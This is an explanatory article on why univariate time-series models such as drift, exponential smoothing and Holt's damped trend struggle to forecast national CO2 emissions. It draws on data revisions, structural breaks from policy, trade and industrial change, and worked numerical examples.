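# Why univariate time-series models struggle to forecast national CO2 emissions

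## National CO2 emissions as a series to forecast

A univariate time-series model forecasts a quantity using only its past values. For a country's carbon dioxide emissions, those values are yearly totals. The model estimates how the totals have been changing and extends that pattern into the future, without any information on population, fuel prices or climate law. The usual choices are drift, which adds the average past change for each new year; exponential smoothing, which gives recent years more weight; and ARIMA, a linear model of the year-to-year changes.

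Univariate time-series models are quick to run and need little computation or data. They struggle with emissions because a country's emissions trend can change, sometimes abruptly, when a government alters its policy, trade shifts, or an industry grows or closes. A model fitted to the old trend continues to project it. Most countries' emissions records mainly show growth, so these models typically err by forecasting growth that doesn't happen.

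### What the yearly figures count

Most forecasting work uses territorial emissions, the CO2 released within a country's borders, regardless of who consumes the goods produced. In an example from Our World in Data, the emissions from making imported steel count toward the country that made it. International flights and shipping count toward the world total but not toward any country's. The figures cover fossil fuel burning, some industrial processes and the CO2 that limestone releases in cement making. Deforestation and wood burning are counted separately, under land use.

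Statisticians calculate a country's CO2 emissions from records of how much coal, oil and gas it used and how much cement it made, because no instrument measures the national total. The Global Carbon Project, an international network of researchers, produces the best-known compilation, and *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. The project starts from a dataset that draws largely on United Nations energy statistics and extends it to the latest year with growth rates of energy use from the Energy Institute, an industry body. It replaces these figures where it has better ones, such as the official inventories that industrialised countries submit under the UN climate convention. One country's series may therefore use different methods for different years, and its newest value may be estimated from a growth rate while older values come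 from a fuller count.

Friedlingstein and colleagues warn that every data point, however old, is open to revision. In May 2026 they put world fossil emissions for 2025 at 38.1 billion tonnes, up 1.0% on the year before. By November the next edition, *Global Carbon Budget 2026*, had raised that growth to 1.2%, and Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives the new 2025 level as 38.4 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) puts the upward revision of past emissions at around 0.3 billion tonnes a year and attributes most of it to new research on cement, which seems to reabsorb less CO2 over its lifetime than researchers had thought. The November edition projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, which is a fall from the revised 2025 level but would look like a rise beside the May estimate of 38.1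 billion.

Databases also disagree. The *Country Fact Sheet* from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, puts world fossil CO2 emissions at 39.96 billion tonnes for 2025, about 4% above the Global Carbon Project's figure. Friedlingstein and colleagues say such gaps arise most often because compilers count different sources of emissions. A constant gap in level would do a forecaster little harm, but disagreement about direction is worse. For China in 2025, Friedlingstein and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.4%, while Carbon Monitor, a dataset that infers daily emissions from things like electricity use and travel, showed a fall of 0.6%. Such disagreement most affects methods that weight recent years heavily, because estimates for those years are the least settled.

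The series are also short, normally with between 30 and 60 usable values. The International Energy Agency's annual data begin in 1960 for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and in 1971 for other countries, according to its *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Energy 2026 Edition* (2026). EDGAR's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2025) covers 1970 to 2024, which makes 55 values per country. A national data file from the Global Carbon Project goes back to 1850, but the coal economy of the nineteenth century is a doubtful guide to the 2030s. A forecaster who wants comparable conditions may well start in 1990, which leaves 35 values.

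A series this short leaves little data for fitting a model and even less for testing it. Suppose a forecaster has 55 annual values and wants at least 30 of them to fit the model. The remaining years allow 25 checks of a one-year forecast but only six of a twenty-year forecast, and those six overlap so heavily that they provide little more evidence than a single check.

### Four national histories

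EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025) lists fossil CO2 by country for selected years. Four large emitters show how different the shapes can be (figures in millions of tonnes):

| Country | 1990 | 2000 | 2005 | 2015 | 2024 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 601 | 997 | 1,218 | 2,278 | 3,154 | growth |
| United States | 4,984 | 5,929 | 5,888 | 5,133 | 4,632 | peak and decline |
| Russia | 2,436 | 1,681 | 1,739 | 1,757 | 2,009 | collapse and plateau |
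| China | 2,414 | 3,648 | 6,236 | 10,750 | 13,125 | surge and slowdown |

A trend is the direction and pace of a series, ignoring year-to-year fluctuations. India's is the easiest to describe because its emissions grew by roughly 3.7% to 6.5% a year in every period of the table. In tonnes, the growth varied a good deal, from about 44 million a year in 2000–2005 to 106 million a year in the following decade. A forecaster who assumed steady percentage growth would have predicted the general trend correctly.

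US emissions grew by about 95 million tonnes a year in the 1990s and barely grew between 2000 and 2005. They then fell by about 76 million tonnes a year until 2015 and by 56 million a year from 2015 to 2024. Russia's emissions fell 31% in the ten years after 1990, as the Soviet economy collapsed, and then changed so little that the 2020 total was within 3% of the 2005 total. They have recently trended upwards. China's emissions grew by 123 million tonnes a year in the 1990s and by 518 million a year between 2000 and 2005. Growth slowed to 451 million tonnes a year over the following decade and an average of 264 million a year after 2015, and was 104 million in 2024.

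A structural break is a lasting change in the level, slope or dynamics of a series. Russia's emissions after 1990 show a break in both level and slope, while the turn from growth to decline in US emissions is a break in slope. According to EDGAR, only the financial crisis in 2009 and the pandemic in 2020 have interrupted the steady growth of world greenhouse gas emissions this century, and growth resumed after both, so these were temporary shocks rather than breaks. A forecaster may not be able to tell a break from a temporary shock in the year it happens.

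The trends in the American, Russian and Chinese series can be called structurally complex because they have several phases with different slopes, whose causes lie outside the series. The external causes matter more than the changes in slope, since a model can learn changes that follow a regular pattern from the data. A forecaster with American totals up to 2005 would have seen a decade of growth and a flat spell, but not the changes in power stations, markets and legislation that reduced emissions over the next ten years.

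### Origins, horizons and shocks that last

The forecast origin is the last year of data that a forecaster uses, and the horizon is the number of years from the origin to the year being forecast. A forecast of 2030 emissions from data ending in 2025 has a horizon of five years. The choice of origin can greatly affect the forecast. India's emissions grew by only 16 million tonnes a year between 2015 and 2020 but by about 199 million a year between 2020 and 2024, mostly because the pandemic lowered emissions in 2020. A slope fitted in 2020 would therefore have produced a very different forecast from one fitted in 2024.

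Many models use the year-to-year changes in a series instead of its levels. Calculating these changes is called differencing. India emitted 3,015 million tonnes in 2023 and 3,154 million in 2024, so the differenced value for 2024 is +139 million tonnes. The differenced series is one value shorter than the original and usually has a steadier average, which makes it easier to model.

Whether differencing is the right treatment depends on what happens after a shock. One possibility is that emissions follow a fixed line and any departure from it fades, so that a recession year pulls the total down and later years climb back to where the line would have been anyway. The other is that each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

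emissions this year = emissions last year + average change + new shock

In a series with a unit root, shocks are permanent because each one carries into the starting point of every later year, and the series has no fixed trend line to return to. After a drop like the one in 2020, a forecaster who assumes a fixed trend line expects a rebound that makes up the lost ground, while one who assumes a unit root expects growth to resume from the new, lower level. Telling the two cases apart takes a long record, and a structural break within that record makes it harder.

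### Measuring how wrong a forecast was

Three error measures turn up again and again in studies of emissions forecasts. The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average gap between forecast and outcome with the plus and minus signs dropped; the textbook chapter *Error measures* points out that forecasts of 10 and 6 are equally wrong when the outcome is 8. The mean absolute percentage error, MAPE, divides each gap by the outcome before averaging. The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the midpoint between forecast and outcome. (Definitions of sMAPE vary a little; this is a common one.)

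The simplest forecast at the end of 2015 is that emissions will stay at that year's level. For India, that forecast is 2,278 million tonnes, and EDGAR's figures are 2,357 million for 2020 and 3,154 million for 2024. The errors are 79 and 876 million tonnes, so the MAE is 477 million tonnes. These errors are 3.3% and 27.8% of actual emissions, which gives a MAPE of 15.6%. Dividing each error by the midpoint between forecast and actual emissions gives 3.4% and 32.2%, for an sMAPE of 17.8%. For the United States, the same method gives an MAE of 583 million tonnes, a MAPE of 12.9% and an sMAPE of 12.1%.

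The forecast error was therefore larger for the United States in tonnes but larger for India in percentage terms. *Forecast evaluation methods* explains that MAE grows with the scale of the data and percentage measures do not, so MAE is nearly useless for comparing a large emitter with a small one. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* lists one of these percentage measures, sMAPE, among those in the M3-competition, a contest between forecasting methods. sMAPE was higher than MAPE for India, where the forecast was too low, and lower than MAPE for the United States, where the forecast was too high. This is because sMAPE divides the error by the midpoint of the forecast and actual values, and a forecast that is too high raises that midpoint. When a model projects growth that doesn't happen, sMAPE therefore makes the error look somewhat smaller than MAPE does.

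### Emissions in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the Global Carbon Project projected world fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes for the year, down 0.4% on 2025, with a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Carbon Brief attributes the dip largely to oil, where emissions fell 1.9% after the Iran conflict and the closure of the strait of Hormuz. Coal emissions rose slightly. The table compares the 2026 projections from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) with the 2025 estimates and ten-year averages that Friedlingstein and colleagues published in May.

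| | Average yearly change, 2015–2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | +2.5% | +0.4% | −0.9% |
| United States | −1.2% | +2.5% | −1.3% |
| European Union | −2.5% | −0.1% | −1.5% |
| India | +3.6% | +1.1% | +4.4% |

Emissions growth in a single year can be far from the ten-year average and sometimes has the opposite sign. US emissions rose in 2025 because high gas prices and cold weather increased coal burning, then began falling again. India's emissions had their slowest growth in two decades, according to Carbon Brief's *Emissions* archive, and then grew well above their average rate the next year. In February 2026, the same archive reported that China's emissions had been "flat or falling" for 21 months, but by June it reported a 2% rise early in the year. They are projected to fall slightly over 2026 as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether they have peaked or only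 paused before rising further. Glen Peters of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, commenting on the world total in the Global Carbon Project statement, said that a one-year drop is a peak only if structural change is behind it. Yearly totals alone do not show what caused a drop.

For the Global Carbon Project's 2025 estimates, Friedlingstein and colleagues used monthly energy data for the European Union, a government energy outlook for the United States and national statistics for China. Much of this information covered months that had already passed, so their work is closer to early measurement than to forecasting. A univariate model has none of this information and can only extend past emissions totals.

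A forecaster who uses only past emissions has to anticipate much larger changes over five or twenty years than over one, as the four countries show. Between 2023 and 2024, the largest change among them was India's 4.6%, so repeating the previous year's figure would have come close for all four. From 2015 to 2020, the changes ranged from a 13% fall in the United States to an 11% rise in China. From 2005 to 2024, emissions fell by 21% in the United States, rose by 16% in Russia, more than doubled in China and grew by 159% in India.

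## How policy, trade and industrial change alter the trend

A country's emissions depend on how many people live there, how much they earn, how much energy the economy uses to earn it and how much CO2 each unit of energy releases. The Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya, writes this as a product:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO2 per unit of energy

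Income here means GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year. The equation is true by definition, because population, income and energy cancel out, each appearing once as a multiplier and once as a divisor. *Structural Breaks in Carbon Emissions* (Yao and Zhao, 2022), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), links the third term to the structure of an economy, since heavy industry needs more energy per unit of income than services do. It links the fourth to the economy's choice of fuels. Coal releases the most CO2 per unit of energy, followed by oil and then gas, while wind and solar power release almost none.

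Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a small change in a logarithm is close to a percentage change. The growth rate of emissions is therefore roughly the sum of the four growth rates. Suppose population grows by 0.5% a year and income per person by 2.5%, while energy per unit of income falls by 2.0% and CO2 per unit of energy by 0.5%:

0.5 + 2.5 − 2.0 − 0.5 = 0.5

Adding the terms gives emissions growth of about 0.5% a year, close to the 0.45% from multiplying them out. If the country then starts replacing its coal plants and CO2 per unit of energy falls by 3.0% a year instead, emissions fall by about 2.0% a year, even though the economy is growing as before. Starting from 100, emissions would be about 82 after ten years. A forecast that continued the old growth rate would put them at 105, which is 29% too high.

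The same total can also come from very different economies. The last row of this table adds an economic boom to the switch away from coal (figures in % a year):

| | Population | Income per person | Energy per unit of income | CO2 per unit of energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | +0.5 | +2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Switch from coal | +0.5 | +2.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
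| Switch during a boom | +0.5 | +5.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

A forecaster who sees only emissions can't distinguish the first row from the third. When the boom ends, emissions in the third case start falling by 2.0% a year, which the forecaster couldn't have predicted from the earlier totals.

World emissions currently mask an offset of this kind. A 2026 study in *Nature Climate Change*, cited by Carbon Brief, estimates that growth in solar, wind and electric vehicles now cancels about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. Offsets also occur between sectors. According to *Countries with sustained greenhouse gas emissions reductions*, most countries with lasting declines in emissions achieved them while their economies grew, but their transport emissions were stable or in many cases rose.

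The identity shows which term moved but not why, and the terms affect one another. In Yao and Zhao's example, a farming country industrialises, and its new factories raise both its income and the energy it uses per unit of income. Finding the cause of a change requires information about what happened in the country.

### Policy and fuel switching

Britain generated about two-fifths of its electricity from coal in 2012 and none after late 2024. In mid-2013 the government introduced a carbon price floor, which set a minimum price for the CO2 that power producers released. Coal plants release roughly twice as much CO2 as gas plants for the same electricity, so the charge raised the cost of coal power more. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, found two downward breaks in emissions from British power stations, in 2015 and 2016.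 They also point out that, around the same time as the price floor, the government subsidised renewable power and held auctions for it, tightened air pollution standards and announced that coal plants would have to close.

The end of coal power still affected UK emissions in 2025. Evans and Nam (2026), in *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low*, estimate that coal use roughly halved that year and that the closure of the last coal power station accounted for more than half of that drop. (The 2.4% covers all greenhouse gases, not only CO2.) But gas generation rose, adding to emissions, because coal had gone, nuclear output was at its lowest in half a century and electricity demand grew by 1% (Evans and Nam, 2026, *UK renewables enjoy record year in 2025*). The largest fall in emissions was in industry, where they dropped 12% after blast furnaces closed, according to provisional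 government figures reported by Reuters (Twidale, 2026).

Closing coal plants cut Britain's emissions, but a country can only do this once. A model that continues the decline from those years will be accurate only if another cut of similar size follows, whether from cars, heating or further factory closures. That may happen, but the reasons to expect it have to come from outside the emissions series.

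In the United States, market forces caused much of the change in trend. Shale drilling greatly increased the supply of natural gas, and its price fell by about 81% between June 2008 and August 2009, based on figures in Yao and Zhao. Power companies burned more gas and less coal. Yao and Zhao connect this switch with the Energy Independence and Security Act of December 2007, but that law mainly aimed to reduce energy imports.

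The gas price fell during a deep recession, so their effects on emissions are hard to separate. Yao and Zhao found a downward turn in the US trend in 2008, but it disappeared once they allowed for GDP, and they conclude that the recession caused it. But a recession can't explain why emissions kept falling for years after the economy recovered. Their GDP-adjusted results also contain a downward step in 2015, which fits fuel switching better. Fuel switching can also reverse, as it did in 2025, when gas became expensive and the US burned more coal.

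### Trade

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, which gave its exporters more secure access to foreign markets. Its emissions grew about four times as fast between 2000 and 2005 as they had in the 1990s. Much of the new industry ran on coal. Yao and Zhao find that in 2001 China's emissions began to grow faster than GDP growth alone would explain.

China's emissions trend changed around the time it joined the WTO, but the country was also building housing, roads and power stations for its own use, which took enormous amounts of steel and cement. The national total combines emissions from this construction with emissions from making exports, so it doesn't show what caused the change.

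A consumption-based total does separate them, because it assigns emissions to the country that uses the goods:

consumption-based emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

Suppose a country closes a steelworks that released 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year and buys the same steel from abroad, where a mill that relies more on coal releases 12 million tonnes to make it. The country's territorial emissions fall by 10 million tonnes, while its consumption-based emissions and the world's emissions both rise by 2 million. A univariate model fitted to the territorial series would not distinguish the closure from any other decline. If several plants moved abroad over a decade, the model would estimate a downward trend and extend it, even after the last steelworks had closed.

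Forecasters could use the consumption-based series instead, but statisticians need detailed trade tables to calculate it, so they publish it later and must make more assumptions. It also measures something different from national climate targets, which normally refer to territorial emissions.

### Industrial collapse

Central planning ended when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Heavy industry lost its guaranteed customers and much of its cheap energy, and many plants closed or ran far below capacity. Yao and Zhao find that emissions trends in Russia and Ukraine turned downward in 1991, and that Russia's turned upward in 1998. A forecaster in 1990 would have fitted a model to decades of mostly rising Soviet emissions.

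German reunification in October 1990 had a similar cause but a less visible effect. The former East Germany had a lot of heavy industry, which shrank quickly once it had to compete with western firms. After adjusting for GDP, Yao and Zhao find that Germany's trend turned down in 1991. In the unadjusted totals, the slope didn't change that year, but they step down in 1992. Germany's economic growth offset part of the decline, as the boom does in the table above.

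### Supply shocks

In 2026 the war in Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, and oil prices rose. Carbon Brief reports projections that oil emissions will fall by 1.9% worldwide and by 4.6% in China, the largest drop of any major region. China's total emissions are expected to fall by only 0.9%, because oil supplies a fairly small part of its energy and, according to the Global Carbon Project, its coal emissions rose by 0.3%.

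The timing of the drop in emissions and the fuel involved both suggest that the war caused it. *Heat-trapping carbon pollution drops, but scientists cite the Iran war* (Borenstein, 2026) quotes CICERO researcher Glen Peters, who argues that a gradual move away from oil would have produced a slow peak and decline. Instead, oil emissions were still rising when they suddenly dropped by about 2%. The Global Carbon Project's announcement attributes the drop to both the conflict and the expansion of solar and wind power. These explanations can both be right, because clean energy had already slowed the growth of emissions so much that a modest oil shock was enough to turn it negative.

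It's less clear whether the drop will last. World emissions also fell in 2009 and 2020, but rose again both times. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute, a German research group, told Borenstein that some shifts are permanent this time, especially the rapid switch to electric vehicles in Asia. He also said the global peak is near or has already arrived.

An earlier oil shock seems to have changed the trend. Yao and Zhao find that emissions in the United States, Germany, France and Canada turned downward in 1980, and suggest that the likely reason was lower oil use during the oil crisis. If high prices last long enough for people to replace their cars and boilers, emissions may not return to the old path when prices fall. A forecaster at the end of 2026 has one year of lower emissions, which is consistent with either a temporary drop or a lasting change in the trend.

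### Finding the breaks before the causes

In all of these cases, researchers start from a known event and look for its effect. This can mislead them, because a researcher who knows that Britain put a price on carbon will notice the fall in emissions that followed but may overlook equally large falls in countries that passed no such law. Several research teams have therefore searched emissions data for breaks at any date first, and then looked for causes.

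Yao and Zhao tested for breaks in the emissions trends of the 20 countries with the largest cumulative emissions, using annual totals from 1965 to 2019. They adapted a method that the econometrician David Hendry had applied to British emissions. For each year, they created one variable that lets the level of emissions step up or down from that year on, and another that lets the slope change. This gives about 110 possible breaks for 55 data points, too many to estimate at once, so an algorithm tests them in blocks and discards those that aren't statistically significant.

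Without adjusting for GDP, Yao and Zhao found about 120 breaks, of which only 16 were downward changes of slope since 1990. They conclude that most changes of trend came from economic restructuring or crises, and that the two main climate treaties, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, produced no visible change of trend. Their tables leave some doubt about Kyoto, because the trends in France, Italy and Spain all turned downwards in 2006, a year after the treaty took effect and the European Union opened its carbon market. All three turns remain after adjustment for GDP.

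Some of the 120 breaks are probably false. Yao and Zhao used a 5% significance level, at which the method keeps about 5% of irrelevant candidates by chance. With 110 candidates per country, that could produce five or six false breaks in each, and they found about six. A stricter 1% level, which should keep only about one false break per country, gave fewer breaks but results they describe as very similar. The large, well-known breaks are therefore more reliable than the full list.

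Matching the breaks to causes is harder still. Yao and Zhao connect a downward turn in China's GDP-adjusted trend with the government's response to severe air pollution in January 2013, but their method dates the turn to 2012, a mismatch they attribute to statistical error. They also note that Ukraine's emissions stepped down in 2014, after the country introduced a carbon tax in 2011. But war also began that year in Ukraine's eastern coal and steel region, which seems a much more likely cause. Yao and Zhao acknowledge that their data don't allow a causal analysis and that their explanations rest on case studies.

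A larger study, *Trend Changes and the Driving Forces of Environmental Indicators in Countries Worldwide* (2024), found more breaks but had weaker explanations for them. It examined 143 countries from 1990 to 2019, smoothing emissions into three-year averages and applying the Chow test, which checks whether separate straight lines before and after a given year fit the data significantly better than a single line. It found 540 breaks in 141 countries. Emissions started rising or rose faster after 264 of the breaks, and started falling or fell faster after 99. They kept rising more slowly after 113 and kept falling more slowly after 64.

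That is nearly four breaks per country within the 22 years in which the method could detect any. The smoothing may have inflated the number, because each year's emissions enter three of the averages. This makes neighbouring values similar, but the standard Chow test assumes that errors in different years are independent.

The breaks cluster in 1994, when 55 countries had one, and in 2014, when 64 did. The two economists suggest that the first cluster reflects energy prices around the Gulf War, three years earlier, and the second reflects targets that countries set after the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. With gaps that long, many other causes are possible. The year 1994 was also the first in which their method could find a break, so it may have assigned changes from the preceding years, including the Soviet collapse, to that year.

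They then used an extended Kaya identity to see which terms had changed. It splits CO2 per unit of energy into CO2 per unit of fossil fuel and the fossil share of all energy, so a switch from coal to gas shows up in the first term and a switch from coal to wind in the second. This narrows down the possible causes of a break, but it can't identify a particular policy.

### Crediting a break to a policy

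Stechemesser and colleagues went further by comparing 41 countries, which produced 81% of world emissions in 2019, and looked separately at buildings, electricity, industry and transport. Their model predicts a sector's emissions from GDP, population, weather and the country's own trend, and uses other countries as a control group. A break is a lasting fall below that prediction. Because the control group experiences the same world recessions and fuel prices, the comparison removes many causes that would confound a single-country study.

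They found 69 such falls between 2000 and 2020, averaging 19.4%. Buildings had 24, transport 19, industry 16 and electricity 10. They then compared the dates with about 1,500 climate policies in an OECD database. For 63 of the 69 falls, a government had adopted or tightened at least one policy within two years of the fall.

The control group gives good reason to believe that emissions fell by more than expected, but the match in timing adds only modest evidence that a particular policy was responsible. Spread over 41 countries, four sectors and 25 years, 1,500 policies come to about one every three years in each national sector, so a window reaching two years either side of a randomly chosen date would often contain one. About 70% of the matched breaks also coincide with two or more policies, and Stechemesser and colleagues say they can't rule out that one policy in a mix caused most of the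 reduction.

British electricity is among the better-supported cases. The breaks in 2015 and 2016 are close to the downward steps that Yao and Zhao, using a different method, found in Britain's national total in 2014 and 2016. The mechanism is also clear, since the price floor made coal more expensive to burn than gas. Stechemesser and colleagues also cite earlier studies that credit the price floor with large cuts, including a review of carbon pricing around the world. *The power of carbon pricing* (Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) later applied stricter statistical criteria to that review's evidence and was left with only nine effective schemes, eight in China and one in the United States. Piseddu and colleagues don't conclude that the other schemes failed, because they argue that most carbon prices are too low for the available studies to detect their effects reliably.

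The search for sudden falls also misses policies that work slowly. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies*, Michael Grubb of University College London called the study the most sophisticated to date but said it overlooked the combined effect of thousands of smaller measures. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics gave the example of Britain's 2008 Climate Change Act, which created the country's five-year carbon budgets. The act produced no sharp break, so it doesn't appear among the successes. Such a policy changes the trend a little each year, which a forecaster would also have trouble seeing in the data.

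*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) presents a method that copes better with gradual change. The paper tests it on road transport emissions in 15 European countries from 1995 to 2018, where a 2022 study by Nicolas Koch and colleagues had found ten significant falls of between 8% and 26%. The method calculates the probability that each possible break belongs in the model, instead of keeping or discarding the break outright, and accepts those with a probability above 50%. It can also add up the evidence over two or three neighbouring years, with a higher threshold for the wider window.

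Konrad and colleagues' results largely agree with the earlier ones and add falls in several countries, including France in 2002–05 and the Netherlands in 2012–16, but they do not give a total. Some of the new falls have plausible causes. Denmark raised the required share of biofuel in transport fuel from almost nothing to about 5.75% during its fall of 2010–14. The causes of others are doubtful. Sweden introduced no major reform during its fall of 2014–16, and neither did Denmark in 1999–2000, so Konrad and colleagues point to the gradual tightening of existing measures. They avoid strong causal claims because climate policy can be credited with these falls only if nothing else important changed at the same time, which is hard to check.

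The exact date of a break is hard to identify because a step change in emissions in 2010 differs from one in 2011 in only one year of data. The break-detection method can therefore usually place a break within a window of years, but not in a particular year. This weakens any attribution of a break to a law that relies on a close match between their dates.

Structural breaks can also raise emissions. Tebecis and Crespo Cuaresma (2025), in *A dataset of structural breaks in greenhouse gas emissions*, searched 37 sectors in the 38 OECD countries from 1995 to 2022, again allowing for GDP and population. For CO2 they list 540 downward breaks and 639 upward ones, with some counted more than once because the search covered two overlapping groups of countries. Climate policy can hardly explain the upward breaks. Their causes may include a new factory, a closed nuclear plant or a change in how a country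 compiles its figures. The opposite events must sometimes cause downward breaks that are also unrelated to climate policy.

All of these searches rely on hindsight, because a lasting change can be told apart from a bad year only once later data arrive. The Kyushu economists could not detect breaks in the last four years of their data, where a missed break would do the most damage to a forecast.

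## How drift, ARIMA and exponential smoothing produce a forecast

A univariate model can forecast without dating a break or explaining it. It needs only a level to start from and a slope to continue, and most of the common methods combine them in the same way:

forecast for h years ahead = starting level + h × slope

Each forecast usually starts at or near the latest value. The methods differ mainly in the slope, especially in how much weight they give old years when estimating it.

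In a hypothetical country, an emissions index rises by 5 points a year from 100 in 1980 to 250 in 2010, then falls by 3 points a year to 220 in 2020, the forecast origin. If the decline continues at that rate, the index will be 190 in 2030. From these 41 annual values, the standard methods give 2030 forecasts ranging from 190 to 250.

### The random walk and drift

The random walk forecast repeats the last value for every future year, so it gives 220 for 2030. It is right if future rises and falls cancel out. Forecasters often use it as a benchmark because it needs no estimation.

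A random walk with drift adds the average past change for each year ahead. Averaging all the yearly changes gives the same answer as a much shorter calculation, because every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once:

slope = (last value − first value) ÷ number of steps

The example has 40 steps, so the slope is (220 − 100) ÷ 40 = 3, and the 2030 forecast is 220 + 10 × 3 = 250. The forecast rises from the first year, even though emissions have fallen for ten years. According to *4.3 ETS with trend*, the trend comes from all the data, so the change in 1981 counts as much as the change in 2020. The forecast is right if the next decade resembles the average of the past four, three of which were decades of growth.

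The slope also depends on where the data begin. If the series started in 1990, at 150, the slope would be 2.3 and the forecast 243. Starting in 2000 gives a forecast of 230, and starting at the peak in 2010 gives 190. Real series are just as sensitive. In EDGAR's data, US emissions to 2024 have a drift of −10 million tonnes a year if the series starts in 1990 and −66 million if it starts in 2005.

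Some forecasters apply drift to the logarithm of emissions, so the forecast changes by a constant percentage each year instead of a constant amount. The index grew by an average of 2.0% a year between 1980 and 2020, and continuing that rate gives 268 in 2030. Percentage growth suits a country like India, but any error in the growth rate compounds every year. OTexts' *7.4 A taxonomy of exponential smoothing methods*, part of an online textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, leaves out smoothing methods with percentage trends because they tend to forecast poorly.

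### Simple exponential smoothing

The simple version of exponential smoothing tracks only a level, which is a weighted average of past values:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

The weight α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the latest value has a weight of 50%, the one before it 25%, the next 12.5% and so on. OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* rearranges the formula to show how the level responds to mistakes:

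new level = old level + α × latest forecast error

If emissions are 10 points below the forecast, a model with α = 0.5 lowers its level by 5 points. The forecast for every future year is the latest level, so it is a flat line, like the random walk's forecast.

In the example, an α of 0.5 gives a forecast of 223, slightly above the last value because an average of past values lags behind a falling series. With an α of 1, the lag disappears and the method becomes the random walk. When a series has a strong trend, old values are poor guides to the present level, so the best-fitting α tends to be close to 1. Simple smoothing will therefore often give almost the same forecast for national emissions as repeating the last value.

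### Holt's linear trend

Holt's method, named after the economist Charles Holt, adds a slope and updates it every year as well:

new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × (old level + old slope)

new slope = β × (new level − old level) + (1 − β) × old slope

forecast for h years ahead = level + h × slope

The slope weight β (beta) determines how quickly the estimated slope follows a change in the data. Its effect is easiest to see when α is 1, so that the level always equals the latest value. In this example, the estimated slope in 2010 is 5 after thirty years of steady growth, and emissions then fall by 3 a year. The 2011 change is 8 below the estimated slope. With β at 0.05, the model lowers the slope by 5% of that gap, from 5 to 4.6. The slope falls to 4.2 in 2012 and is still positive in 2020, after ten years of decline.

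For any β, the slope in 2020 is −3 + 8 × (1 − β)¹⁰. The second term is what remains of the old growth.

| Slope weight β | Estimated slope in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +1.8 | 238 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 218 |
| 0.2 | −2.1 | 199 |
| 1 | −3.0 | 190 |

The forecast of 238 is right if the decline was mostly temporary and emissions go back to growing at about a third of their old rate. The forecast of 218 is almost flat, although the data contain no flat period, because thirty years of growth and ten of decline happen to cancel out at that weight. With β at 1, the slope is the latest yearly change, so the forecast of 190 is right if that change continues.

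A high β makes the forecast trend more sensitive to temporary fluctuations in emissions. With β at 1, the model would project the effect of one mild winter or one recession forward as a permanent trend. Software normally chooses the α and β that would have given the smallest one-year-ahead errors over the whole history. This favours a low β when the yearly noise is large compared with the changes in slope. Weights chosen for one-year-ahead forecasts may not suit a ten-year forecast made after a turn in the trend.

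The method also needs a starting slope, which matters for a long time when β is low. With β at 0.05, it still has a weight of 13% after 40 updates. The forecast of 238 in the table assumes a starting slope of 5. A common alternative is to fit a regression line to all 41 values and start from its slope of 3.7, which lowers the forecast to 236.

Starting values can have a much larger effect in practice. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, ran Holt's method on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series from an earlier forecasting contest. The contest's organisers had estimated starting values by running the method backwards through the data, which often produced negative initial forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie kept the same equations but estimated the starting values with a regression line. The average percentage error at 18 steps ahead fell from 48.3% to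 24.8%.

### Damped trends

Even with better starting values, the straight line in Holt's method tended to overshoot at long horizons. *7.2 Trend methods* reports the same tendency to forecast too high. Gardner and McKenzie therefore added a damping factor φ (phi), which shrinks the slope a little more for each year ahead:

forecast for h years ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × slope

This becomes Holt's method when φ is 1 and simple smoothing when φ is 0. In the example, with a fully adapted slope of −3 and a φ of 0.9, the forecast falls by 2.7 points in the first year, 2.4 in the second and about 1.0 in the tenth. The total fall over the ten years is 17.6 points, which gives 202 for 2030.

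The yearly falls add up to a finite amount however far ahead the forecast goes:

long-run forecast = level + slope × φ ÷ (1 − φ)

The damped forecast never falls below 220 − 27 = 193, so it cannot reach 190 in 2030 or any later year. Damping flattens any trend, which lowers the forecast for a country whose emissions are rising and raises it for one whose emissions are falling. This reduces the error when growth doesn't last, but emissions in a country that is steadily phasing out fossil fuels will end up below the forecast.

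*Damped trend exponential smoothing*, a later paper by the same two researchers, interprets φ more intuitively, as a measure of how persistent the trend is. In their model, a φ of 0.9 means the current slope has a 90% chance of continuing each year, and so about a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

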